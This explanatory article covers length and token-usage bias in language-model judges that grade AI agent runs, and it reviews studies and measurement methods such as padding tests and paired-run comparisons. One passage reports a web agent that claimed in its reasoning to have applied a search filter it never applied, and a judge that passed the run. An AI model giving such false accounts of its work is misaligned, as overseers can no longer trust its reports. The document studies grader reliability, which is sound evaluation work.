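# Length and token-usage bias when models grade AI agents

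## What is being graded, and what counts as a length bias?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools (programs that run a command, open a file or search the web) and reading their results. Developers test agents on sets of tasks and score each run. Human experts score well but slowly, so for many tasks a second language model, the model judge, reads a record of the run and grades it. Model judges are suspected of length bias, which means giving a longer answer, or a run with more activity, a better grade than its quality deserves. This bias is hard to check for because longer runs may really succeed more often, or less often, than short ones, and an accurate judge would then grade them differently. Whether the judge favours length is therefore a separate question from whether longer runs succeed more often.

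### One run, from request to grade

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers building on Claude, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The agent runs the project's tests and gets three failures. It opens auth.ts and the test file, edits auth.ts, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then writes "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now" without calling a tool, and the loop ends.

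Each of these four rounds is a step. A step usually has one message and one tool call, although the second and third here have two calls each. The trajectory, also called a transcript or trace, is the full record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. Usage of "turn" varies. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent, uses it for everything from the user's request to the closing message, while Anthropic's setting for the maximum number of turns counts only those with a tool call. The auth.ts run has one turn by the first convention, three by the second, and four if every step counts as a turn, so step counts from different systems may not be comparable.

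Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the auth.ts run, an outcome grader would look at the repaired file. A process grader would look at how the agent got there, such as whether it ran the tests before editing or kept repeating steps without making progress. OpenAI offers developers process grading, which it calls trace grading and contrasts with black-box evaluation. Anthropic advises that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee.

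A model judge can do either job in one of two formats. In pointwise grading, it scores one run alone, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). In pairwise grading, it chooses the better of two attempts at the same task, sometimes with a tie allowed. A pairwise judge can compare the lengths of the two attempts, but a pointwise judge sees only one run, so only that run's absolute length can affect its score.

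In both formats, the judge reads a text prepared from the agent's run. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tests model judges against expert labels on 1,302 trajectories of web-browsing agents. It treats the preparation of the judge's input as a separate design choice, with options ranging from a bare list of actions to another model's summary of everything the agent saw. Its own judge receives the goal, then the page address, action and reasoning for each numbered step, then the last state of the page. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) can present the same trajectory as a compact list of tool calls and their results or as a full trace that includes the agent's thoughts, and the judge can see that an agent is talkative only in the full trace.

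The choice matters for more than length. In one failure that Lù and colleagues describe, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter and never succeeded, but wrote in its reasoning that it had. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run.

### Four quantities called length

People who say that a run was "long" may mean any of four things, and the auth.ts example has a different number for each.

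| Quantity | In the auth.ts run | Does a model judge see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the final output | 9, plus the edited code | Yes, if it grades the output |
| Steps | 4 | Only if it gets the trajectory |
| Tool calls | 5 | Only if it gets the trajectory |
| Total tokens | about 29,000 read, on the assumptions below | Seldom |

Language models read and write text in word fragments called tokens. Token usage here means the total number of tokens a model reads and writes during a run, counting a token again each time the model re-reads it.

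The 29,000 comes from assuming that the agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and that each tool call, together with its result, adds 1,000. The four steps then read 5,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 tokens. A more cautious agent that makes the same five calls one at a time needs six steps and reads 45,000 tokens, about 55% more. It produces the same edit and the same nine words, and two of the four measures are unchanged.

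The judge's input usually doesn't include the token total. In the auth.ts example, the total arrives in a separate result message after the agent has finished. Anthropic's sample set-up for evaluating a coding agent lists the numbers of turns, tool calls and tokens as metrics to track, separately from the graders. The judge prompt that Lù and colleagues print contains numbered steps but no token count. A judge can't reward a total that isn't in its input. If its scores still rise with token usage, the explanation must be either something that is in the input, such as more steps or wordier messages, or the quality of the work.

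Logs can also omit part of an agent's token consumption, so a run that used many tokens can leave a short trajectory. According to Anthropic's API documentation, the API returns the model's reasoning as a summary or an empty field and charges the same either way. Some agents also hand parts of a task to subagents, which have their own conversations. According to the guide to the agent loop, only a subagent's final response returns to the main agent, and the standard usage field covers only the main loop. A different field holds the total including subagents.

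### Why tokens grow faster than steps

The arithmetic above follows from how the loop works. As Bolin describes it, the program around the model appends each tool result to the existing prompt and then sends the model the lengthened prompt. Call the starting context c tokens and suppose that each step adds k. The first step reads c tokens, the second c + k, the third c + 2k, and step number i reads c + (i − 1)k. Over n steps the total input is

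nc + kn(n − 1)/2.

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. With c = 5,000 and k = 1,000, an agent reads 100,000 + 190,000 = 290,000 tokens in a run of 20 steps and 200,000 + 780,000 = 980,000 in a run of 40, so doubling the steps multiplies the tokens by about 3.4. The two terms are equal at 11 steps. In longer runs, most of what the agent reads is its own earlier activity.

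A judge reads the record only once. If it received the full record, including the starting context, it would read about 45,000 tokens for the 40-step run and 25,000 for the 20-step run. The longer run therefore has 2 times as many steps, 3.4 times as many agent input tokens and 1.8 times as much text for the judge to read. A statement such as "scores rise with length" means little unless the reader knows which of these was measured.

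Real runs depart from the formula. The increment k varies, since opening one large file can add thousands of tokens in a single step. When the history approaches the model's input limit, many agents compact it by replacing older messages with a summary, so the history shrinks before growing again. Providers can also cache the processed form of text the model has already read, which makes re-reading much cheaper. Bolin notes that with successful caching, the cost of running the model grows linearly instead of quadratically. Cached tokens still count toward token usage as defined here. The basic picture holds in practice. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that input tokens, mostly from cached re-reading, make up most of what coding agents consume.

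### When a higher score is a bias

The definition that does the most work here is a causal one. A judge has a length bias if its score changes when length changes and the quality being graded does not. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, give the general form. They study reward models, which are models that score responses, often for use in training, and they define a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute as the average treatment effect

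E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))].

For length, X is the task, Y(1) is a long version of the work, Y(0) is a short version that differs only in length, R is the score, and E is the average over tasks. A positive value means that the judge scores the long version higher on average, and a negative value means that it scores the short version higher. Both are biases.

Subtracting the average score of short runs from that of long runs is not a reliable way to measure length bias. Reber and colleagues show that this kind of comparison picks up everything else that varies with the attribute being studied, so the difference can be large even when the model is insensitive to that attribute. Suppose that long runs pass their tests 70 percent of the time and short runs 50 percent, and that a judge agrees with the tests in every case. Long runs score 20 points higher, but the judge has no length bias. The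 comparison can also hide a real bias. If agents take more steps when they are stuck, long runs might pass 40 percent of the time and short runs 60 percent. A judge that wrongly passed another 20 in every 100 long runs, because they looked industrious, would pass 60 percent of each group, and the comparison would show no difference.

Under this definition, longer work can still earn a higher grade. If the agent in the auth.ts run had gone on to run the rest of the project's tests, found that its fix broke a login page, and repaired that, the run would have been longer and the result better. The same is true of written answers. *Penalizing Length* (2025), on automatic scoring of translations, distinguishes two ways a text can grow, by adding correct content and by becoming wordier while content and quality stay fixed. Only the second can expose a bias. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*,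 tests both with pairs of answers. One set matches an answer with an expanded version about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should call a tie. Another matches a complete answer with a truncated one, and the judge should choose the longer. Researchers still dispute how much of the preference for long answers is a preference for content. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work arguing that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information.

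Agents add a case that seldom comes up with written answers. If the agent re-runs the three tests after they have already passed, and they pass again, the code is no better. Rewarding that call would be effort bias, meaning credit for tool calls or retries that did nothing for the task. If the agent instead runs a different set of tests and they pass, the code is still no better, but a judge that cannot run it has more reason to believe it works. A somewhat higher score is then reasonable if the score expresses how likely the fix is to be correct. If the score is supposed to measure the fix itself, two identical files should get identical grades. Many rubrics don't specify which meaning is intended, and the choice seems to me a matter of convention.

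Rubrics can also reward length more or less openly. One rubric that Soumik tries has five criteria: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth. A longer answer has more chances to earn marks for completeness and depth. If the criteria include thoroughness, a judge that gives more credit to a run that covers more cases is following its instructions, and anyone who dislikes the result should change the rubric. Rewarding useless padding would still be a bias, because a repeated sentence covers no further case and should earn nothing under any of the five criteria. Other criteria favor shorter runs. Lù and colleagues ask their judge whether the agent succeeded, and separately whether it did anything unnecessary that risked side effects, whether it performed only the actions it needed, and whether it looped without progress. A padded run should keep its mark for success and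 lose marks for efficiency. "Quality unchanged" therefore always means unchanged on the particular criterion being graded.

The word "length" in the definition is still imprecise. An experimenter can lengthen a run by repeating sentences, inserting idle tool calls, or having the agent restate its plan at every step, and a judge may not react to all of these alike. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that when an experiment edits a model's input, the effect of a variable has no unique value unless one specifies how the text changes. Its remedies, taken from the literature on causal inference, are to specify the change, to show that the effect is stable across several versions of it, or to establish when an average over versions is meaningful. Existing tests mostly specify the change. KC appends redundant repeated steps to a correct trajectory and counts how often the judge prefers the longer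 one. *VoirDire* (2026) instead instructs a model to shorten a text while keeping every fact, number, name and claim. Both tests estimate a length bias, but their estimates need not agree.

### Graders that run tests

Code can be graded without a judge. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports from Python projects, grades an agent by running the project's test suite. A solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. A verified outcome is success established by tests like these, a known answer or human annotation. A test-based grader would give the auth.ts run the same verdict whether it took four steps or forty, and however long its closing message was.

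Some automatic checks are less neutral. Lù and colleagues cite a web task with the answer "Acadia National Park". The official rule requires an exact match, so it fails an agent that names the right park in a full sentence. Length can also change a verified outcome before grading begins. Many set-ups cap the number of turns or the money spent, and a cap of two turns would have stopped the auth.ts run before the edit.

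Because a test suite is neutral about length, it doesn't detect waste. A one-line correction and a new 500-line login system both pass if they satisfy the tests, no matter how many tokens the second used or how much trouble it causes the next programmer. Tests of correct behaviour are not designed to find this kind of over-engineering, meaning code, abstraction or features beyond what the task needs. Evaluators who care about it usually add a second grader. Anthropic reports that evaluations of coding agents typically combine unit tests for correctness with a code-quality rubric scored by a language model, which makes length bias possible again.

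## Do model judges prefer longer answers?

Researchers first suspected length bias in models that judge single written answers, which involve no steps or tool calls. Judges from 2023 preferred longer answers, and some did so overwhelmingly. Among later judges, some favour longer answers and others favour shorter ones, and much depends on whether the longer answer in the test also contains more useful content.

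### The tests of 2023

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues published an early test along with MT-Bench, a set of questions and paired answers. They took answers to questions that ask for a list, such as examples of round fruits, and lengthened them by repeating items already in the list. They then asked a judge to compare each padded answer with the original. Preferring the padded list was a mistake, because the repeats added no information. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 preferred the padded list less than 10% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred it more than 90% of the time.

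Repeated list items are easy to spot and few tasks call for a list, so Saito and colleagues tested ordinary answers. They had a small model, Vicuna-7B, write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, including one for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 compared pairs of these answers in both orders, and a pair counted as a draw unless the same answer won both times. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in word count was large. In one verdict, it justified choosing a blog post by the wider range of experiences the post covered, which may be a good reason. Saito and colleagues accept that the experiment doesn't show a bias by itself, because the longer answers may have been better.

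They then used human choices as the standard. A public dataset holds pairs of conversations in which a person has marked the more helpful assistant. Saito and colleagues put such pairs to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and computed

P(judge disagrees | person chose the shorter) − P(judge disagrees | person chose the longer).

A positive value means that when the judge disagrees with people, it tends to prefer the longer answer. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428, so their biases were much closer than the list test suggested.

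This measure can be positive without any length bias. People in the dataset also tended to choose the longer text. If longer texts are better more often, human choices of the shorter text are more likely to be mistakes than choices of the longer one, so an accurate judge will disagree with them more often. Suppose that the longer text is better in 70% of pairs, and that the person and the judge each pick the better one 80% of the time, independently and regardless of length. The judge then disagrees with 42% of the human choices for the shorter text and 26% of those for the longer, which gives a score of 0.16. Part of GPT-4's score of 0.328 may come from this effect.

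Even then, the direction of the preference varied by task. Saito and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 preferred short summaries when it rated faithfulness and coverage. The effect was strong only in pointwise grading.

### Length or information?

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges respond to the information in a long answer and not to its length as such. They split the quality of an answer z to an instruction x, as judged by e, into two parts:

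Q_e(z|x) ∝ D_e(z|x) + H_e(z|x).

D is desirability, the probability that the judge would accept the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, and by definition it does not depend on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is to someone who has read the instruction.

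In Hu and colleagues' main experiments, a 2023 version of GPT-4 both wrote and judged answers to the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark. An answer pasted three times in a row lost to the single copy more often than it won. Rambling answers full of broad, unrelated details lost heavily. But detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. Adding a prompt that asked for rich detail, relevance and logic raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

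This explains why crude padding fails with a capable judge, and it fits GPT-4's result on the repeated lists. It doesn't settle whether the preference for detailed answers is a bias, because Hu and colleagues define quality as whatever the judge prefers, and define both of its parts relative to the judge. By this definition, a judge that preferred far more detail than any reader could use would still be recognising quality. Measuring entropy doesn't settle the question either, because a surprising detail can be useless to the person who asked.

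Hu and colleagues then propose comparing answers only with reference answers of similar length, because they think length should not confound an assessment of content. This treats information almost as a nuisance, although the other half of the paper counts it as part of quality. The difference matters in their own example, where a model asked whether a tweet was offensive wrote more than 500 words about context and nuance. GPT-4 preferred this answer to a much shorter reference answer, but people preferred the reference.

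The decomposition explains part of the apparent length bias and reclassifies another part as legitimate. Whether that second part is legitimate depends on how much detail the task called for, which the tested judge's own scores can't settle. That requires an outside standard, either pairs of answers with the same content but different lengths, or human choices.

### The same content in more words

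Soumik's expansion pairs, which an unbiased judge should call ties, were meant to hold content fixed. They cover 50 questions, ten each from mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual questions and instruction following. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the base answers, which average 64 words, and the expansions, which average 178. A judge's score is

P(prefers longer) − P(prefers shorter).

A judge scores +1 if it always picks the longer answer and 0 if it always calls a tie. In the 25 truncation pairs, the complete answers average 485 words and the truncated ones average 182.

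| Judge | Score, earlier version | Score, revised version | Score on 34 true expansions (reconstructed) | Chose complete over truncated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | −0.20 | +0.44 | +0.18 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.24 | +0.40 | +0.12 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.36 | +0.24 | −0.09 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.21 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.76 | −0.12 | −0.65 | 100% |

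In the revised version, three judges favour the longer answer and two are close to neutral. With 50 pairs, the margin of sampling error can reach 0.28 either way, so the GPT-4o and Claude scores are consistent with no bias, and the Gemini 2.5 Flash score is borderline.

The earlier version of the paper reported a negative score for every judge, and Soumik concluded that current models prefer concision. The reversal between versions appears to come from a scoring error in the earlier one. It defined the bias score as P(prefers A) − P(prefers B) and assumed that the expanded answer, in slot A, was the longer one. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the expanded answer was shorter than the base answer, so the score counted a judge that chose the longer answer as preferring the shorter one. In the revised version, Soumik identifies the longer answer by counting tokens.

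The arithmetic supports this explanation. Reversing the sign of 16 pairs out of 50 can move a score by at most 2 × 16/50 = 0.64. The scores of Llama, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude each moved by exactly that much, as they would if these judges had chosen the longer answer in all 16 reversed pairs. If the verdicts stayed the same between versions, the two scores also give each judge's score on the other 34 pairs, where the expansion was longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's two scores average 0.08, so its score on those pairs would be 0.08 × 50/34, or about 0.12. The fourth column of the table gives this result for each judge, but it is approximate, since some verdicts evidently did change. With other prompts a few scores moved by slightly more than 0.64, and GPT-4o's score in the table moved by only 0.20.

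If this reconstruction is right, the apparent preference for length comes largely from the 16 pairs in which the expansion failed. An "expansion" shorter than its base may well have been incomplete or otherwise worse, in which case the judges were right to choose the longer answer. Soumik kept these pairs in the revised score. Excluding them would give a cleaner test, and the result might be closer to the earlier conclusion than to the revised one, at least for Claude.

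The truncation pairs can't show whether a judge prefers longer answers, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would get all 25 right. Soumik argued that judges that reject padding and still choose the complete answer must be attending to quality, but this doesn't apply to a judge that also favours the padded answer. One of the revised paper's main claims is still that all five judges prefer concision, which contradicts the revised scores.

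Lengthening the correct and the incorrect answer in turn avoids some of these difficulties. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports such a test on reward models, using school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. A model rewrote solutions to be at least two to three times longer while keeping the same final answer. The researchers then measured how often each reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one, first when the correct solution was concise and then when it was verbose. Length should not affect this accuracy. Four of the five reward models did better when the correct solution was concise, and one of them, AllenAI-Llama-8B, fell from 81% to 56% when it was verbose. The fifth, DeBERTa, had the opposite bias, scoring 50% when the correct solution was concise and 84% when it was verbose. Reward models are not prompted judges, but the result shows that a preference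 for either brevity or length can greatly reduce a grader's accuracy.

### Judges compared with people

People also tend to choose longer answers, so a model judge's preference for length may be no stronger than a human grader's. In *MTalk-Bench*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) had both people and models compare pairs of spoken answers, with length measured in seconds. The longer answer's win rate exceeded the shorter one's by 12.9 percentage points with human judges, 14.2 with GPT-4o Realtime, 4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.3 with Qwen-Omni-Turbo.

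In the study by Du and colleagues, Qwen-Omni-Turbo chose the longer answer 58.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 56.7 to 60.6) and people did so 56.5% of the time (53.6 to 59.3), which is only weak evidence that this judge differs from people. The paper's discussion compares length-bias scores of 17.3 for model judges and 12.9 for people, but the 17.3 is Qwen-Omni-Turbo's score alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro differed most from people, and it favoured length less than they did. Du and colleagues did not match the content of the answers, so some of the preference for longer answers, among both models and people, may have been for better answers.

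Agreement with people is also a different standard from the causal definition of bias. Saito and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to prefer longer answers from human preference data. A judge that reproduces this human preference exactly is useful for predicting what users will like. But when the task is to grade correctness, the judge is still biased, as are the people whose preferences it learned.

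Formatting complicates the comparison, because longer answers often have more headings and lists. Soumik and one other person compared 30 pairs of texts with the same content, one in markdown (text with headings, bullets and bold type) and one in plain prose, and picked the version they would rather read and use. They chose markdown in 57% of their verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 97%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 83%, Llama in 73% and GPT-4o in 53%. Two annotators are very few, but that alone can't explain how much more often the Gemini models chose markdown. If a padding test adds bullet points along with the extra words, this preference could easily look like length bias.

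### Judges that reason before answering

A judge may resist padding better if it works through both answers before giving a verdict. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* with Qwen3-4B, a small model that can run with or without a reasoning stage. They took pairs with a verifiable right answer and had another model make the rejected answer wordier. The judge's consistency was 73.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with it. On hard chat questions, reasoning raised it from 59.5% to 71.9%.

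Reasoning made this judge better at nearly everything, though. When Jayarao and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, reasoning raised the judge's consistency on the same two categories of question from 74.6% to 88.2%, a larger gain than in the padding test. The experiment shows that a reasoning judge is less often misled by a wordy wrong answer, but not that reasoning affects length bias in particular.

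Soumik's results suggest the opposite. When the judges were told to analyse the answers step by step before giving a verdict, Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at +0.40 and the other four judges' scores rose. GPT-4o went from −0.04 to +0.26, and Claude from −0.12 to +0.06. These scores also include the 16 faulty pairs, but the pairs were the same under both prompts, so they can't easily explain the rise.

The two experiments set the judge different tasks. In Jayarao and colleagues' pairs, one answer is wrong, and careful reading can find the error. Soumik's expansion pairs are supposed to be ties, but a judge told to analyse them at length may find a difference anyway, most likely in the longer answer's extra material. Claude's results on MT-Bench fit this explanation, since its share of ties fell from 24% to 4% under the step-by-step prompt. But GPT-4o's share rose from 4% to 11%, so a drop in ties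 can't be the whole explanation. Prompted reasoning may also differ from reasoning that a model has been trained to do.

### Judges released in 2026

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, eight of them released between January and March 2026. For each judge, they computed the correlation between its verdicts and the difference in length between the two MT-Bench answers it compared. All 21 correlations were below 0.011, including those for Claude Opus 4.6 (0.0032), GPT-5.4 (0.0018) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.0007). They conclude that sensitivity to verbosity has fallen substantially over the past two generations of models.

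The evidence that model judges' preference for longer answers has declined is weaker than it looks. Norman and colleagues compare their correlations with a different quantity, the shares of variance that studies from around 2023 attributed to style and length. They also did not match the answers on content, so if the longer answers tended to be worse, that could be hiding a preference for length.

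All five of Soumik's judges are among the 21, which allows a direct comparison. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 on the expansion pairs but has a correlation of 0.0011 here. Both figures could be right, because a judge might use length only when it can't otherwise separate two answers. Such a judge would show little length bias on MT-Bench, where most pairs of real answers differ in quality, and much more on pairs built to be equal. The faulty expansion pairs may also explain some of the discrepancy.

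The correlations are also oddly small. With MT-Bench's 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically move a correlation by about 0.02 in either direction even if the true value were zero. All 21 judges fall within 0.011 of zero, which is surprising even given that they judged the same pairs. Norman and colleagues presented every pair in both orders. If the calculation pooled the two orders without reversing the length difference for the second, a real preference would cancel out and leave values like these. This is only a possibility, but anyone could check it once Norman and colleagues release the individual verdicts, as they plan to do.

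They acknowledge that they used only one pairwise rubric and switched off reasoning in the seven judges that have a built-in reasoning stage, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results don't describe these judges with reasoning on. They still recommend that people validating judges stop treating verbosity bias as a main concern under standard pairwise rubrics. That recommendation seems premature without a padding test on the same models.

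## How can a length bias be measured in agent runs?

Evaluators can measure a length bias in agent runs in three ways. They can add useless steps to a run and grade it again. They can take pairs of runs and compare the judge's accuracy when the better run is longer with its accuracy when the better run is shorter. Or they can fit a regression to runs the judge has scored. Adding steps is an experiment, so it gives the most direct evidence that length itself changes the score. The other two methods use ordinary run data, but they need verified outcomes, and unmeasured quality differences can look like a length bias.

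### The padding test

A padding test changes a run's length and leaves the agent's work alone. It has four steps.

1. Collect finished runs, both successes and failures, with verified outcomes.
2. Copy each run and insert redundant steps, such as opening a file that the agent has already read. Verify the outcome again.
3. Have the judge score both versions. A pairwise judge compares them twice, once with the padded run first and once with it second.
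4. Repeat the grading on unchanged copies, to learn how far verdicts drift by chance.

In pointwise grading, the estimate of the bias is the padded run's score minus the original's, averaged over pairs. In pairwise grading, it is the share of verdicts for the padded run minus the share for the original, a signed score that Soumik used for written answers. Each pair needs to be judged in both orders because some judges favour whatever they read first. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer most of the time on 21 of 29 questions. A judge that always chose the first run would score zero over both orders, but it would appear to favour padding if the padded run always came first.

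The fourth step matters because judges often change their verdicts when the same comparison is repeated. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison with the model's randomness setting at zero. The overall score moved by about one point, but the verdict changed between win, tie and loss on 21.2% of the prompts. It changed on 43.4% of the prompts that the judge had rated exactly even, compared with about 5% of those with the clearest verdicts. A run and its padded copy are nearly even by design, so a pairwise padding test relies on the kind of comparison where verdicts are least stable.

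If a fifth of the verdicts change after padding, chance alone may explain it. To account for chance when a judge's instructions change, Yorke takes the share of outcomes that differ between two set-ups and subtracts the average share that changes when each set-up is rerun. In one comparison, 41.6% of outcomes differed between the set-ups. Rerunning them changed 21.2% of outcomes for one and 5.6% for the other, an average of 13.4%, which left an excess of 28.2 percentage points. An evaluator can do the same with pass/fail verdicts on original and padded runs. The padded copies need their own re-grading because the two rerun rates can differ this much. The average signed difference between padded and original verdicts is also needed, to show the direction of the effect.

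All of this grading should happen in one session. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) gave one judge the same 100 correct runs in August and October. The judge flagged 33 as faulty in August and 23 in October, when a newer version of the software was running the model. An evaluator who graded the originals in August and the padded copies in October could mistake that difference for an effect of padding.

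### Choosing the padding

Mohammadi's experiment on faults is also a good guide to editing a run's length. The agent works at a simulated customer-support desk. Mohammadi changes one step in a correct run and replays the edited list of calls in a fresh copy of the environment, so that every tool result is real. Padding a run needs the same care. Calls that only read information are safer to add. Looking up an order a second time is harmless, but a second refund call could pay the customer twice, which would make the longer run worse.

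The result also depends on the kind of padding. *TrajBias* (He, 2026) applied controlled edits to coding-agent runs and had seven judges score them. It reports that trajectory length did not influence the scores, but that judges systematically marked down runs in which the agent made an error and recovered. If an evaluator pads a run with failed attempts and corrections, the result will mix this penalty with any effect of length. Repeated successful calls, failed retries and restated plans should therefore be tested separately.

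Padding can also fail to reach the judge. Four of Mohammadi's six fault types leave the agent's final reply unchanged, so a judge that reads only the request and the reply gets the same input with and without the fault. This judge flagged between 34% and 76% of those faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the unedited originals just as often. In a padding test, it would show no response to extra steps even if it had a length bias. Software that shortens the record can cause the same problem less visibly. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* describes a system that replaces text repeated from earlier steps with a short marker before the judge reads the run, so repeated steps would nearly vanish. A null result would suggest that padding of this kind has little effect on the system's grades, but it would not be evidence about the judge model itself.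 Evaluators should therefore compare the texts that the judge receives for the padded and original runs.

Even a careful padding test measures only how a judge responds to one artificial kind of length. Mohammadi's results suggest how much that can matter. A judge told to check each step flagged 44 of 50 runs that Mohammadi had cut short, but only 6 of the 13 faulty runs from a real agent, all of which had also stopped early. Extra steps that an agent takes on its own may likewise look more purposeful than inserted ones, so a judge that recognizes inserted steps as padding may still reward the agent's own.

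One compromise is to have a model produce the different lengths. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) does this with medical reports. It prompts the same models for a concise but complete interpretation, an ordinary one and a detailed one, then fits a line relating score to length. These texts are more natural than padded ones, but a detailed interpretation may contain more correct findings, so part of the slope may be deserved credit. This problem is greater with agents, since an agent told to be thorough may also solve more tasks.

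### BabelJudge

KC's BabelJudge automates the pairwise test. It damages a copy of a known-good reference in a controlled way and treats the original as the right choice, so nobody has to label the pairs. For agent runs it offers nine kinds of damage, including wrong arguments, invented tool calls and step_pad, the repeated steps described earlier. BabelJudge shows the judge each pair in both orders, and the share of verdicts for the padded run measures length bias.

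KC's published results cover only written answers and come from one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The answers were padded with repeated sentences. The table shows the judge's choices on padded answers next to its error rate across all five kinds of damage to text.

| Language | Picked the padded answer | Picked the damaged answer, all five kinds |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7.5% | 18.5% |
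| Hindi | 25.0% | 16.5% |
| Arabic | 17.5% | 23.0% |
| Swahili | 17.5% | 34.0% |

A rate of 25% doesn't by itself show a preference for length, because a judge that guessed would pick the padded answer half the time. The right-hand column shows roughly how often this judge errs anyway, and padding misled it more often than damage in general only in Hindi. The comparison is imperfect, since KC counts ties in the first column but leaves them out of the second. The samples are also tiny, with each figure in the first column coming from 40 comparisons (ten reference answers, two levels of damage and two orders). The gap between English and Hindi is 3 choices against 10. The padding was also slight, since both levels add just one repeated sentence by KC's printed formula.

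When applying BabelJudge to agents, it is worth checking the padding rate directly, because the overall reliability score deducts nothing for padding until the judge picks the padded version more than half the time. There are also two reasons to adapt the design. First, it counts the original run as the right choice, but under a rubric that covers only success, the right verdict is a tie. Second, it pads only correct runs, and a judge that resists padding in these may still overrate a failed run that is long and full of activity.

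### Accuracy when the better run is longer

Real runs of different lengths avoid the artificiality of padding. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, studied judges that compare two answers to a question about an image, with human choices as the standard. They define length bias as

LB = (accuracy when the preferred answer is longer) − (accuracy when the preferred answer is shorter).

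A judge that ignores length should do about equally well in both groups, and a judge that favours long answers should do better in the first group. GPT-4o's LB was 32.9 percentage points.

This is the measure Saito and colleagues used, expressed in terms of agreement instead of disagreement. It has the same weakness when the standard is human choices, which can be wrong.

Agent runs offer a better standard, because tests can often establish which run succeeded. For each task that some of the compared agents solve and others fail, an evaluator pairs a successful run with a failed one and notes which is longer. The judge is right if it prefers the successful run or gives it the higher score. The length bias is the judge's accuracy on pairs where the successful run is longer, minus its accuracy on pairs where the successful run is shorter. Because both runs attempt the same task, differences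 in task difficulty can't explain why one got the higher score.

The two groups of pairs may still differ in how hard they are to judge. Suppose that most short failures are runs in which the agent gave up, while most long failures are near misses that end with a confident report. The failed run will then usually be easier to reject when it is the shorter of the two, so the judge will be more accurate on pairs where the successful run is longer, even if length does not affect its decisions.

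Zou and colleagues also sorted the pairs by which answer was more informative, meaning richer in explanation, facts and examples. GPT-4o agreed with people in 85.3% of pairs where people preferred the more informative answer and in 26.3% where they preferred the less informative one, a gap of 59.0 points. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the gap was still 44.6 points. Because informativeness is related to length, a judge with such a strong preference for it would get a positive LB on most collections of answers, even if length itself didn't affect its judgments. LB is therefore good for detecting errors in a direction associated with length, but it can't identify their cause.

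Measuring accuracy separately on pairs where the more informative answer is right and pairs where it is wrong reveals a bias that overall accuracy conceals. In Zou and colleagues' data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in only 32% of pairs, and GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 66.5%. If the two kinds of pair had been equally common, the same accuracy on each kind would have given an average of 55.8%, little better than guessing. Similarly, a judge that favours long runs will look accurate on a test set where long runs usually succeed and much less accurate on one where they usually fail.

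### Regression on existing runs

The simplest analysis of existing data is to correlate scores with length, but the result is easy to misread. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that on one dataset, word count has a correlation of 0.71 with human essay scores and 0.47 with Llama-3.1-70B's scores. On a second dataset, the correlations are 0.18 for people and 0.33 for the model. Neither of the model's correlations measures bias, because longer essays may be better. The model's lower correlation on the first dataset also doesn't prove that length affects its scores less than it affects people's, because random error in the model's scores would weaken the correlation too.

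A regression can compare runs that had the same outcome. For run r by agent a on task t, let S be the judge's score, Y the verified outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) and L the length. The equation is

S_tar = βY_tar + λ ln L_tar + τ_t + α_a + ε_tar.

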